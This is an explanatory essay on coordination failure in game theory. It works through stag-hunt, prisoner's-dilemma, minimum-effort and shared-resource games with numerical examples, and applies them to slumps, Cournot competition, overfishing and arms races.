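# Coordination failure in group effort: why groups stay at outcomes that are worse for everyone, and when agreements can get them out

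## Effort games and what it means for an outcome to be worse for everyone

A team has to write a report, which is finished only when the slowest member is done. A member gains nothing by working faster than the others. So if the members all expect each other to be slow, each has good reason to be slow too. The report then comes out late, although everyone on the team would have preferred it early.

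This is an example of an effort game, an idea from game theory, which is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Several players each choose a level of effort, expressed as a number. Each then receives a payoff, which measures how well that player does after taking into account the burden of the effort. Effort can be the hours a boat spends fishing, the output of a factory or the number of missiles a state buys, and more of it may be good or bad for the other players. Economists study these games because players who all choose sensibly can get stuck at one outcome when another would be better for all of them.

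### One report, two authors

Suppose the team has only two people, Ada and Ben, who each write half of the report before a fixed deadline. Each can work one week or two. The report is only as good as the half with less work in it, so each author gets 2 points for every week in the lower of the two efforts and loses 1 point for every week of their own work. If both work two weeks, each gets 4 − 2 = 2. If both work one week, each gets 2 − 1 = 1. If Ada works two weeks and Ben works one, the lower effort is one week, so Ben gets 2 − 1 = 1 and Ada gets 2 − 2 = 0. In the table, Ada's payoff comes first.

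| | Ben: one week | Ben: two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Ada: one week | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Ada: two weeks | 0, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is the smallest version of what economists call a minimum-effort game. The four pairs of numbers are the ones Tyran uses to introduce the subject in the encyclopedia entry *Coordination Failure*.

A player's best response is the effort that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If Ben works one week, Ada gets 1 from working one week and 0 from working two, so her best response is one week. If Ben works two weeks, she gets 1 from working one week and 2 from working two, so her best response is two weeks. Ben's best responses to Ada's effort are the same.

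A Nash equilibrium is a set of efforts from which no player gains by changing only their own. The report game has two equilibria in which neither author randomizes: both work one week, or both work two. In a third, each tosses a coin to choose between one week and two. The mismatched cells are not equilibria. When Ada works two weeks and Ben one, for example, Ada would gain by doing less and Ben by doing more.

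One outcome Pareto-dominates another if at least one player is better off in it and nobody is worse off. In the report game, two weeks of work each gives payoffs of 2, 2, which Pareto-dominates the 1, 1 from one week each. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no feasible outcome dominates it. Only 2, 2 is efficient in this game, but 1, 1 is also an equilibrium because neither author can do better by changing effort alone.

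John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, thought Nash's equilibrium too individualistic because it rules out only gains from moving alone, not gains that several people could make by changing course together. Bowles and Chen (2025), in *Allocation, Distribution, and Policy*, a collection of problems in microeconomics, report that Nash supposedly replied that this was the American way. To defend the assumption that Ada and Ben can't simply agree, they cite David Hume's remark that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand people can hardly do so. The two-person tables stand in for much larger groups, whose members often have no way to make joint commitments.

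### Spillovers and best responses

Effort games differ in two respects that are easy to confuse. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, a paper on why whole economies get stuck in slumps, define both with a single function, V(eᵢ, e). This is the payoff of a player who chooses effort eᵢ while all the others choose e.

Spillovers are the effect of the others' effort on a player's payoff, holding the player's own effort fixed. They are positive if ∂V/∂e > 0 and negative if ∂V/∂e < 0. Ben's second week can help Ada and never hurts her, whereas a boat that fishes the lake for an extra hour leaves fewer fish for the others.

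The other respect is what the others' effort does to a player's best response. Efforts are strategic complements if more effort by the others makes a player want to do more, and strategic substitutes if it makes a player want to do less. Here the sign of the cross-derivative ∂²V/∂eᵢ∂e decides. A player chooses the effort at the top of their payoff curve, where a little more of it adds nothing: ∂V/∂eᵢ = 0. Now let the others work harder, and suppose that the cross-derivative is positive. Extra effort is then worth slightly more to the player than it was, so at the old choice it is worth more than nothing, and the top of the curve has moved towards higher effort. The slope of the best response comes out as

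−(∂²V/∂eᵢ∂e) / (∂²V/∂eᵢ²).

The payoff curve bends downwards, which makes the lower term negative, and so the slope has the same sign as the cross-derivative.

The report game has a kink where the two efforts are equal, and Cooper and John note that their calculus does not directly apply to this kind of production. The definitions in words still fit. Ada's best response is to match Ben's effort, so the efforts are complements.

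A formula that Bowles and Chen use shows how separate the two features are. Let one player's effort be a, the other's A, and the first player's payoff

u = α + βa + γA + δaA − λa².

The spillover is γ + δa, but the best response is (β + δA)/2λ, which doesn't contain γ. So two pairs of people can respond to each other in exactly the same way even if extra effort helps the other person in one pair and harms them in the other. How people respond to each other therefore doesn't show whether they would all like more effort or less.

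The two features give four combinations.

| | Complements: others do more, I want to do more | Substitutes: others do more, I want to do less |
|---|---|---|
| Positive spillovers: others' effort helps me | Two authors of one report | Housework in a shared home |
| Negative spillovers: others' effort hurts me | Spending to keep up with the neighbours | Fishing the same lake |

All the examples except the report example come from Bowles and Chen, who use tax competition between states in its place. In their housework example, each hour one partner puts in leads the other to put in exactly an hour less, and if one partner can commit first, that partner does no housework at all. In the spending example, people work longer hours because others do, since their enjoyment depends partly on how they compare with others, and both sides would be happier if both cut back.

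### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

There are two ways a group can get stuck in an outcome that is worse for everyone. The report game, traditionally called the stag hunt, shows one of them. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each would rather share a stag, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases hares gets nothing. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares separately are both equilibria.

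The other trap arises when a diligent author can cover for an idle one. If Ada works and Ben slacks, the report still comes out well, but Ben gets 3 and Ada, who did all the work, gets 0. Tyran makes the same change to his own table by altering two cells.

| | Ben slacks | Ben works |
|---|---|---|
| Ada slacks | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Ada works | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

Now slacking is Ada's best response whatever Ben does, which makes it a dominant strategy. She gets 1 instead of 0 if he slacks, and 3 instead of 2 if he doesn't. Slacking is also dominant for Ben, so the only equilibrium is for both to slack and get 1 each, although both would prefer to get 2 each, as they would if neither slacked. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but who both do worse if both confess than if both keep quiet. Every outcome except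 the equilibrium is Pareto-efficient, meaning that nobody can gain unless somebody loses. An efficient outcome can still be unfair, as when Ben gets 3 and Ada gets nothing.

Economists have long made this distinction. Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, a paper on how much a society ought to save, separated an "isolation paradox" from an "assurance problem". Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, restates both for many players. In the isolation paradox, a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players, defecting is best no matter how many others cooperate. In the assurance problem, cooperating is best if all the others cooperate, but not otherwise. This version of the stag hunt is fragile, because distrust of one player is enough to make cooperation fail.

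In a stag hunt, nobody has a reason to leave the better outcome once the group is there. Tyran attributes the failure to reach it to strategic uncertainty, meaning doubt about what the others will do, and finds no conflict of interest behind it. Ada gets 1 for certain from one week of work, and from two weeks she gets 2 if Ben does the same and 0 if he doesn't, so she should work two weeks if she thinks the chance that Ben will is at least a half. Bowles and Chen describe a case that requires more confidence, in which two farmers can each plant a crop or plan to steal the other's. Planting brings 1 if the other farmer plants too and −1 if the other steals, while stealing brings 0.5 from a farmer who plants and 0 from one who doesn't. A farmer should therefore plant only if the chance that the other will is at least two thirds. *Co-ordinated contributions*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture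 Organization (FAO), argues that in small groups of this type a conversation beforehand, or one player who visibly goes first, will very probably bring about the better outcome. Shared expectations may be all that is missing, though two thirds is a lot of confidence to expect from farmers with no particular reason to trust each other.

In a prisoner's dilemma, confidence that the other player will cooperate doesn't help the players reach the better outcome. Bowles and Chen describe two fishers, Alfredo and Bob, who can each fish for four hours or nine, with payoffs in kilos of fish less the cost of the work. If both fish for four hours, each gets 69.1, and if both fish for nine, each gets 62.6. But if one fishes for nine hours and the other for four, the first gets 75.1 and the second 53.9. So even if Alfredo knew that Bob would stop after four hours, he would fish for nine and be 6 better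 off. When the football World Cup comes on television, an hour of fishing costs each of them three times as much as before. Four hours is then the best choice whatever the other does, and both get 65.9. The overfishing ends because the payoffs changed, and neither fisher had to change his mind about the other.

A change in payoffs need not go that far. A fine of 2 on an author who slacks while the other works turns each 3 in the second table into a 1, which reproduces the first table. The game is then a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma, and the authors still have to trust each other to do the work. Hammond describes this conversion, from isolation paradox to assurance problem, as the goal.

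A binding agreement is an agreement on efforts that an outside party or device enforces, such as a court or a deposit that players lose if they break the agreement. A side payment is a transfer that one player promises another in return for particular efforts, as when Ada offers Ben part of her fee if he works the second week.

The table of four combinations doesn't fully determine which of the two traps a group faces. Cooper and John prove that only games where efforts are complements can have several equilibria in which everyone puts in the same effort, but complements don't guarantee them. In Bowles and Chen's model, two workers share their output equally, and each one's effort makes the other's more productive. With the constants in the model set to 1, the only equilibrium has each working a third of the day for a payoff of about 0.28. Both would get 0.5 if they each worked a full day,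 but a worker whose partner does so does best by working half the day. The better outcome therefore isn't an equilibrium, just as it wasn't for the fishers.

### Two meanings of "coordination failure"

Some economists use the phrase "coordination failure" for both traps, and others for only one. In the strict sense, a group suffers a coordination failure when it is at one equilibrium although another is better for everyone. Cooper and John use the phrase this way when they describe an economy stuck at a low level of activity while a better equilibrium exists, and in their conclusion they define it as "multiple, Pareto-ranked equilibria". They are looser in their introduction, where they describe mutual gains that go unrealised because no individual has an incentive to move. Tyran is stricter. He classes the prisoner's dilemma as a cooperation problem instead, and he uses "miscoordination"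 for the case in which Ada works two weeks and Ben one, which is not an equilibrium.

Samuel Bowles uses "coordination failure" in the broad sense. He and Chen apply it whenever people acting without a binding agreement end up with a Pareto-dominated outcome, meaning that another possible outcome would make someone better off and no one worse off. This covers every case in which people miss a mutual gain because no one benefits from changing their behaviour alone. It includes the prisoner's dilemma, and one of Bowles and Chen's main examples is overfishing, which has a single equilibrium.

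This difference matters in practice because someone who takes "coordination failure" strictly will expect a meeting of the fishers to be enough to fix the problem. In a single season, Alfredo and Bob could meet and agree on four hours, but each would still gain by breaking the agreement and staying out for nine.

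## How complementary efforts create several equilibria, some worse for all

Alfredo and Bob's game has only one equilibrium, so they have no better one to move to. Whether a group has several equilibria depends on how strongly each member's best effort responds to everyone else's.

### The reaction curve and the diagonal

Cooper and John analyze a group of identical players who each choose an effort between zero and some maximum. A player who chooses eᵢ when the others choose e gets the payoff V(eᵢ, e). V₁ is the rate at which this payoff changes with the player's own effort, and V₂ is the spillover, the rate at which it changes with the others' effort. Everyone choosing e is an equilibrium if V₁(e, e) = 0, because e is then each player's best response when the others choose e.

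If everyone in a group does a little more, each payoff changes at the rate V₁ + V₂. A group that could set one effort for all its members would therefore stop where V₁ + V₂ = 0, which Cooper and John call a cooperative equilibrium. A player choosing alone has no reason to count the spillover V₂ and stops where V₁ = 0.

An example from Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, makes the conditions easier to see. Traders choose how much effort to put into looking for partners, and the search pays better if others are searching too. A trader gets θ·eᵢ·g(e) minus the cost of the effort, where θ measures how rewarding trade is and g rises with the others' effort. Let the cost be eᵢ²/2, let θ be 6, and let g(e) = (1 + e²)/(11 + e²). The constants have no significance except that they make the answers whole numbers. One more unit of effort brings in 6g(e) and costs eᵢ, so the best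 response is

r(e) = 6(1 + e²)/(11 + e²).

| Effort of all the others | A trader's best response | Payoff to each if everyone chooses this effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.47 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 2.52 | 3.18 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 3.78 | 7.11 |
| 6.65 | 4.91 | 10.56 |
| 8 | 5.2 | 9.6 |

Economists draw the second column as a reaction curve, with the others' effort on the horizontal axis. The equilibria are the points where the curve meets the 45-degree line, on which a player's effort equals everyone else's. Here they are at efforts of 1, 2 and 3.

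### Several equilibria need a steep response

Suppose a game has two such equilibria, one at a low effort L and one at a high effort H. The best response to L is L and the best response to H is H. So when the others' effort rises from L to H, the best response rises by the same amount, and the average slope of the reaction curve between the two points is one. A smooth curve with an average slope of one must have a slope of one somewhere between them.

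Since the slope has the same sign as the cross-derivative of the payoff, the efforts must be complements at least over some range. Weak complements are not enough. Bowles and Chen's two workers, who share their output, have complementary efforts, but an extra hour from one makes the other want to work only a quarter of an hour more, so their reaction curve meets the diagonal only once.

If the slope at an equilibrium is above one, there must be other equilibria. Cooper and John assume that players would make some effort even if the others made none, and less than the maximum if the others made the maximum, so the curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it. If it crosses the diagonal upwards, as it does at effort 2 in the traders' game, where the slope is 1.07, it must also cross downwards at a lower effort and again at a higher one. The number of equilibria is therefore normally odd,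 as Guesnerie (2005) points out in *Strategic substitutabilities versus strategic complementarities*.

Cooper and John find that in a team that shares its output, a steep response is more likely if members' inputs depend heavily on one another, if the returns to one person's extra work diminish slowly, and if the value people place on extra income also falls slowly.

The requirement is weaker for yes-or-no choices. Ball and Romer (1987), in *Sticky Prices As Coordination Failure*, study sellers who must pay a small fixed cost to change a price after the money supply changes. If the change in money is small, nobody pays, and if it is large, everyone does. For changes in between, paying is worthwhile only if the others pay, so both outcomes are equilibria. The largest change in this middle range is 1/(1 − φ) times the smallest, where φ is the percentage by which a seller's ideal price rises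 when all other prices rise by 1 percent. If φ is one half, the largest is twice the smallest. Any φ above zero produces a range with both equilibria.

### More effort is better for everyone, and the best equilibrium still has too little

If spillovers are positive everywhere, everyone prefers the equilibria with higher effort. Cooper and John prove this by following a player along the reaction curve. As the others' effort rises, the player's payoff changes both because the others do more and because the player's own effort adjusts. By the envelope theorem, the adjustment has no first-order effect on the payoff, since V₁ = 0 at a best response. That leaves only the effect of the others' effort, V₂, which is positive. The payoff therefore rises along the curve, and every equilibrium lies on the curve.

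The traders' payoffs confirm this ranking, rising from 0.5 at effort 1 to 2 at effort 2 and 4.5 at effort 3. The ranking can also be shown without calculus. If everyone else moved from effort 1 to effort 3, a trader who stayed at 1 would get 2.5 instead of 0.5, because the others would be easier to find. Moving to 3 is that trader's best response, so it cannot lower the payoff, and it raises it to 4.5.

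Yet even effort 3 is too low. At any equilibrium V₁ = 0, so V₁ + V₂ equals V₂, which is positive, and everyone would gain if they all did a little more. A trader who goes from 3 to 3.1 alone loses 0.005, but if all the traders go to 3.1 together, each gains 0.27. The best effort for all of them to make is about 6.65, which gives each a payoff of 10.56, but a trader who expected 6.65 from the others would choose 4.91.

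At effort 1, the traders are in a coordination failure in the strict sense, and a shared expectation that everyone will go to 3 would be enough to move them there. Effort 3 is still a coordination failure in the broad sense, and reaching 6.65 requires some way to hold traders to more effort than they would choose.

Cooper and John note an exception in their version of a model by the economist Peter Diamond. People get chances to produce something at varying cost, and each then meets one potential trading partner, who may have nothing to trade. Nobody producing is an equilibrium, because nobody has a reason to produce if the others don't. Everyone taking every chance to produce is also an equilibrium, because everyone then meets someone with something to trade. At that point nobody can help the others by producing more, so the spillover is zero and this top equilibrium is efficient.

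### When the slowest member sets the pace

Bryant (1983), in *A Simple Rational Expectations Keynes-type Model*, gave the case that differs most from the smooth one. Output per person equals the smallest input anyone supplies, as in the report that two authors write together. In Cooper and John's account of the model, there is some effort ê at which one more unit of output is just worth one more unit of work. If the others supply less than ê, a player does best to match them, because working more adds nothing to output and working less loses output worth more than the effort saved. If they supply more than ê, the player stops at ê. The reaction curve therefore runs along the diagonal from zero to ê, and any effort in that range is an equilibrium if everyone supplies it.

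The top equilibrium, where everyone supplies ê, is efficient here. Whatever effort a player supplies, they get at most what they would get if everyone else matched it, and that is never more than the payoff at ê. So no outcome gives any player more than this equilibrium does.

The minimum-effort game is a version with linear payoffs. Each player gets a times the lowest effort in the group, minus b times their own effort, plus a constant, where a > b > 0. Let m be the lowest effort among the other players. Up to m, each extra unit of a player's effort raises the group minimum, so their payoff rises by a − b. Beyond m, the minimum stays the same and their payoff falls by b. The best response is therefore m for all such a and b. Unequal efforts can't be an equilibrium, because anyone above the minimum gains by coming down to it. Any common effort e is an equilibrium, and since it gives each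 player (a − b)e plus the constant, everyone is best off at the highest one.

Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, reprint the payoffs from a well-known experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, with efforts from 1 to 7. They correspond to a = 0.20, b = 0.10 and a constant of 0.60. Some of the cases are:

| Lowest effort among the others | You choose 1 | You choose 4 | You choose 7 |
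|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

When everyone chooses 7, each player earns nearly twice as much as when everyone chooses 1. But a player who chooses 7 earns only 0.10 if even one other player chooses 1, whereas choosing 1 guarantees 0.70.

### The multiplier

Complementary efforts also make a group react more strongly to a change than any one member would. Suppose the traders are at effort 3 and trade becomes slightly more rewarding, so that θ rises from 6 to 6.02. A trader who expected the others to stay at 3 would go up to 3.01. But the others have the same reason to do more, and their extra effort makes it worthwhile for each trader to do more again. The slope of the reaction curve is 0.9 here, so the first increase of 0.01 leads to another of 0.009, then 0.0081, and so on. If the slope stayed at 0.9, the total increase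 would be 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten, times the first, taking effort to 3.1. The new equilibrium is 3.09 because the curve flattens as effort rises.

Cooper and John prove the general result for a change that affects just one player. The group's total effort changes by 1/(1 − ρ) times the amount that player's effort would change if nobody else reacted, where ρ is the slope of the reaction curve at a stable equilibrium. This factor is above one if efforts are complements and below one if they are substitutes, because ρ is then negative and the others partly undo the change. The factor is the same as the Keynesian multiplier, as one of their examples shows. In an economy with two sectors, people who earn income in one spend half of it on the other's products, so ρ is a half and extra spending from outside raises output by twice its direct effect.

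### Falling into a low equilibrium and failing to climb out

A slightly larger shock can remove an equilibrium. Suppose trade becomes less rewarding, and θ falls by less than 2 percent, from 6 to 5.9. A trader at effort 3 who expected nobody else to react would cut back only to 2.95. But the whole reaction curve has shifted down and no longer touches the diagonal near 3. If all the traders keep responding to what the others last did, they cut back repeatedly until they reach the only remaining equilibrium, at an effort of 0.92.

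When θ returns to 6, effort 3 is an equilibrium again and still gives everyone a payoff of 4.5. But the traders are at 0.92, where the best response is only slightly higher, so their effort rises gradually to 1 and stays there, with a payoff of 0.5. Everyone gets a ninth of what they got before the shock, even though conditions are the same.

Effort rises to 3 if the traders start just above the tipping point of 2, and falls to 1 if they start just below it. To escape the low equilibrium without a joint decision, they need trade to become more rewarding than it ever was before the shock. The low equilibrium disappears once θ exceeds about 6.13. If θ rises to 6.2, for example, effort climbs to 3.65, and if θ then returns to 6, effort settles at 3. A temporary change in the rewards of trade can therefore have a lasting effect, good or bad. Romero (2011) found this dependence on history in laboratory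 groups that played the minimum-effort game while the cost of effort rose or fell.

In the minimum-effort game, a group can fall to a worse equilibrium and stay there without any change in the payoffs. Suppose everyone chooses an effort of 7, and then one member falls ill and can manage only 4. The others each get 0.70 if they stay at 7 and 1.00 if they drop to 4, so they drop. When the sick member recovers, 4 is that member's best response too, because the others are now at 4 and returning to 7 alone would lower that member's payoff by 0.30.

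### The lowest and the highest equilibrium

Cooper and John's players are identical and choose a single number. In supermodular games, a broad class of games with complementary choices, players can differ and each can choose several numbers. Donald Topkis introduced the class in 1979 and showed that each of these games has a lowest and a highest equilibrium. Every player's effort is at least as small in the lowest equilibrium as in any other, and at least as large in the highest. Vives (1990) proved that equilibria exist, and studied how they are ordered, without assuming that a player's payoff has a single peak.

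A group that starts from zero effort ends up at the lowest equilibrium. The traders' best response to zero effort is 0.55, their best response to 0.55 is 0.69, and the following steps are 0.77, 0.83 and so on towards 1. Effort can't rise past 1, because the best response is below 1 whenever the others' effort is below 1. Similarly, traders who start from a very high effort come down towards 3 but not below it.

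The order and timing of the steps matter little. In *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) show that a wide range of sensible ways of learning leads players into the range between the lowest and the highest equilibrium. Always expecting the others to repeat their last move also leads there, but they call this extremely foolish because players would keep being wrong in predictable ways. Players can also get there by reasoning alone. In Guesnerie's version of the argument, everyone knows that nobody will do less than the best response to zero, so nobody will do less than the best response to that, and so on up to the lowest equilibrium. Reasoning alone takes them no further.

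Milgrom and Roberts also extend the welfare ranking to players who differ. If everyone's payoff rises with the others' efforts, the highest equilibrium is best for all and the lowest is worst. If more effort helps some players and hurts others, they disagree about which equilibrium is best. Their example is a new technology that becomes more useful as more people adopt it. People whom the old technology served badly rank the equilibrium with the most adoption highest, and people whom it served well rank that equilibrium lowest.

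These results do not cover some groups. If players choose several kinds of effort, Vives and Vravosinos (2024) require, in *Strategic complementarity in games*, that doing more of one kind makes a player want to do more of the others. Milgrom and Roberts's definitions also exclude an author with a fixed number of hours, who can write more only by checking less. Cooper and John consider only equilibria in which everyone does the same, but this leaves out little. Vives and Vravosinos note that if identical players each choose one number and their efforts are strictly complementary throughout, every equilibrium without randomizing is of this kind.

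It is less clear how far the theory applies to whole economies, which were Cooper and John's subject. Guesnerie argues that substitutes often outweigh complements in macroeconomic models, including many with Keynesian features. Some evidence does point to complements. Vives and Vravosinos cite a study of Belgian manufacturing in which large firms responded strongly to their competitors' prices, though small firms didn't respond at all. But several equilibria in a smooth game require a response with a slope of at least one, and a strong response can have a smaller slope than that.

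Cooper and John don't explain which equilibrium a group will reach. Their game takes place once, and they leave the role of expectations over time to later work. In the minimum-effort game, the lowest and highest equilibria are the lowest and highest efforts available, so these bounds don't rule out any effort level. *An experimental study of costly coordination* (Goeree and Holt, 2005) points out that the usual refinements, which game theorists use to discard implausible equilibria, don't help either. In its version of the game, a player's payoff is the lowest effort anyone chooses minus c times the player's own effort. Every common effort is an equilibrium whether c is a quarter or three quarters, but people in the experiment chose much lower efforts when c was three quarters.

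## How negative spillovers push effort above what the group wants

When effort hurts the others, players do too much because they ignore the harm, just as players in the traders' game do too little because they ignore how their effort helps the others. In Cooper and John's notation, each player still stops raising effort where V₁ = 0, but the spillover V₂ is now negative. V₁ + V₂ is therefore negative at every equilibrium, and everyone would gain if they all did a little less.

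### Two fishers on one lake

Suppose Alfredo and Bob can choose any amount of effort, not just four hours or nine, and their payoffs are simpler. Each unit of effort earns 12 − S after costs, where S is their total effort, because each unit brings in less the more they fish. In this shared-resource game, a fisher who puts in eᵢ gets eᵢ(12 − S).

If Alfredo fishes a little more, he gains 12 − S per unit of extra effort but loses eᵢ per unit because his existing effort earns less. He stops when the two are equal, so his best response to Bob's effort eⱼ is (12 − eⱼ)/2. Bob responds to Alfredo's effort in the same way. The only equilibrium is 4 each, where a unit of effort earns 12 − 8 = 4 and each fisher earns 16.

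Each extra unit of Alfredo's effort reduces Bob's payoff by eⱼ, which Alfredo ignores. Someone who owned both boats would count this loss and stop at a total effort of 6, earning 36, or 18 per boat if each puts in 3.

But if Bob puts in 3, Alfredo does best by putting in 4.5, which gets him 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25. That is a gain of 2.25 for Alfredo, but it lowers Bob's payoff by 4.5, from 18 to 13.5.

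Holding back alone doesn't help a player either. Efforts in this game are substitutes, and Bob adds half a unit for every unit Alfredo cuts. If Alfredo cut his effort from 4 to 3, Bob would raise his to 4.5, and Alfredo's payoff would fall from 16 to 13.5.

A person can even benefit from being known to put in high effort whatever others do. Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, a study of when mistaken beliefs benefit the people who hold them, use the same game with the 12 scaled down to 1. In one of their examples, a firm is convinced its rival will produce nothing. With the fishers' numbers, if Alfredo held this belief about Bob, he would put in 6 whatever Bob did, and Bob's best response would be 3. Alfredo would get 18 and Bob 9, and total effort would be 9, even further above the best level than at the equilibrium.

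### Competing producers

This game predates the economics of fishing. In 1838 the French economist Augustin Cournot, in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, imagined two owners of identical springs who sell water in the same market and have no costs. If eᵢ is an owner's output and buyers take the total output S at a price of 12 − S, the owners' profits are the same as the fishers' payoffs.

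Cournot's condition for n producers is D + np(dD/dp) = 0, where D is total sales and p is the price. If D = 12 − p, the price is 12/(n + 1), so two competing producers sell at 4 and a single producer sells at 6.

Cournot also explained why two owners don't stay at the more profitable price of 6. Either owner can temporarily earn more by producing more, but the other then responds. In the example, the first owner raises output from 3 to 4.5 and earns 20.25. The second responds by producing 3.75, which cuts the first owner's profit to 16.9, below the original 18. Their further adjustments get smaller and lead to an output of 4 each. Cournot concluded that the better outcome "can only be maintained by means of a formal engagement".

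Here "worse for everyone" means worse only for the producers. If they each cut output from 4 to 3, their joint profit rises by 4, but buyers lose 14 because they pay 6 instead of 4 and buy less.

### More players

The condition 12 − S = eᵢ holds for any number of players, so all of them choose the same effort. With n players, S is n times that effort, which makes the equilibrium effort 12/(n + 1) and the payoff 144/(n + 1)². The best total effort is still 6, and an equal share of the proceeds is 36/n. (Any other division of the 6 units is efficient too, and together these divisions make up the game's contract surface.)

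| Players | Equilibrium effort of each | Equilibrium payoff of each | Effort of each at the joint optimum | Payoff of each at the joint optimum | Payoff to a player who leaves the optimum alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 3 | 18 | 20.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 5.76 | 1.5 | 9 | 14.06 |

In equilibrium, two players earn 89 percent of the maximum joint payoff of 36, and four earn 64 percent. If one player departs from the optimum while the others stay, that player's payoff rises by an eighth when there are two players and by more than half when there are four. As the number of players grows, total effort approaches 12, where a unit of effort earns nothing.

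Gordon (1954) described fisheries this way in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*. He argued that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation reflects the fact that the sea yields no economic rent, which is what a resource earns beyond the cost of working it. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) trace the argument from lectures Lloyd gave in the 1830s to Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which made it famous.

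Karpoff (2021) calls Hardin's version "conceptually flawed". Hardin blamed people exercising free will in a world of limited capacity and emphasized coercion as the remedy, whereas Gordon and other economists before him had analyzed the problem in terms of property rights. The shared-resource game gives Karpoff some support, because a single owner with the same lake and the same freedom as the fishers stops at 6.

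### A better equilibrium that the players miss

When one fisher fishes more, the other wants to fish less. In other settings with negative spillovers, more effort by one player makes the other want to do more, and the group may then have a better equilibrium that it fails to reach. Suppose two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to hold their arsenals steady or enlarge them. In this escalation game, A's payoff comes first.

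| | B restrains | B escalates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A escalates | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 from restraint and 3 from escalating. If B escalates, A gets 0 from restraint and 2 from escalating. Each state does best to match the other, so mutual restraint and mutual escalation are both equilibria, and both states prefer mutual restraint. But A should restrain only if it thinks the chance that B will is at least two thirds, which is why game theorists call mutual escalation the risk-dominant equilibrium.

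Cooper and John note that their ranking of equilibria reverses when spillovers are negative. Players prefer the equilibria with lower effort, and they would be better off still if they all chose some effort below the lowest equilibrium. The escalation game is an exception because no state can do less than restrain, and mutual restraint is efficient.

Milgrom and Roberts's ranking of equilibria for players who differ also reverses. According to *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (2022), if efforts are complements and spillovers are always negative, the equilibrium with the highest efforts is the worst.

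### Restraint is effort with the sign changed

This symmetry is exact. Let E be the maximum effort and let a player's restraint be r = E − e, the effort held back. If a player's payoff is V(eᵢ, e) in terms of effort, then in terms of restraint it is

W(rᵢ, r) = V(E − rᵢ, E − r).

One more unit of restraint by the others is one less unit of effort, so W₂ = −V₂, and negative spillovers become positive. The cross-derivative changes sign twice, once for the player's own choice and once for the others', so W₁₂ = V₁₂. Complements and substitutes therefore stay as they were, and the reaction curve keeps its slope.

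Heller and Winter use this step to treat any game whose spillovers all have the same sign as a game with positive spillovers. They describe producers as choosing unused capacity instead of output. If the maximum effort in the shared-resource game is 12, each fisher holds back 8 in equilibrium, though holding back 9 would be best for both. In the escalation game, restraint corresponds to hunting the stag and escalation to chasing hares.

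The traders' table can be reversed in the same way to describe arms spending. Suppose several states each split a budget of 8 between arms and investment in trade and roads, and this investment pays better when the neighbours are less heavily armed, with the same payoffs as the traders' effort. The traders' equilibria at efforts of 1, 2 and 3 then become equilibria with 7, 6 and 5 spent on arms. The best of these equilibria is 5, but the states would all be better off still if each spent only about 1.35.

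Too much effort can also be seen as too little restraint, so Cooper and John's work on slumps and the literature on arms races and overused commons describe the same structure. Low effort is the bad outcome only when spillovers are positive, because with negative spillovers the group wants low effort and fails to get it.

The relabelling has to apply to all the players, because describing only one of two players by restraint turns complements into substitutes. If extra effort helps the others up to a point and then hurts them, spillovers change sign under either label, and the best equilibrium may be neither the one with the most effort nor the one with the least.

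### Overfishing, long hours and arms races

Whether a better equilibrium exists depends largely on what a player gets for doing more when the others hold back.

In the shared-resource game, each fisher always gains by fishing more while the others hold back, so everyone would be better off if all fished less, but no such outcome is an equilibrium. *SOFIA 2026*, the FAO's latest report on the world's fisheries, reports a wild catch of about 92 million tonnes in 2024 and between 86 and 94 million tonnes a year since the late 1980s. According to a news article on the report, also titled *SOFIA 2026* (Jennifer D., 2026), 37.6 percent of assessed marine stocks are overfished.

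The World Bank's *The Sunken Billions Revisited* estimated that overfishing costs about $83 billion a year in lost benefits. According to the Bank's announcement, carried by Globalnyt (2017), fishing less would raise the industry's yearly profits from about $3 billion to $86 billion and would also increase the catch once stocks had recovered. Fishers were therefore earning about 3.5 percent of the profit available to them. In the shared-resource game, players earn so small a share only if there are more than a hundred of them.

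Real fisheries are more complicated than the game. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a study by Huang and Smith of North Carolina shrimp boats, whose owners decide each day whether to go out. Each boat that goes out leaves fewer shrimp for the others and raises their costs by crowding them. The two harms may partly offset each other, since crowding can discourage boats from going out and so protect the stock.

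Overfishing can be avoided. *Charting the Course on Recreational Fishing Data* (Grimm, 2026), a message from a senior official of the US government's ocean agency, reports that 96 percent of US stocks are not subject to overfishing, the highest share ever. The US figure measures how hard boats are fishing now, while the FAO's counts stocks that are already too small, so the two aren't directly comparable. The United States sets legal catch limits, which change what a boat gains by fishing more.

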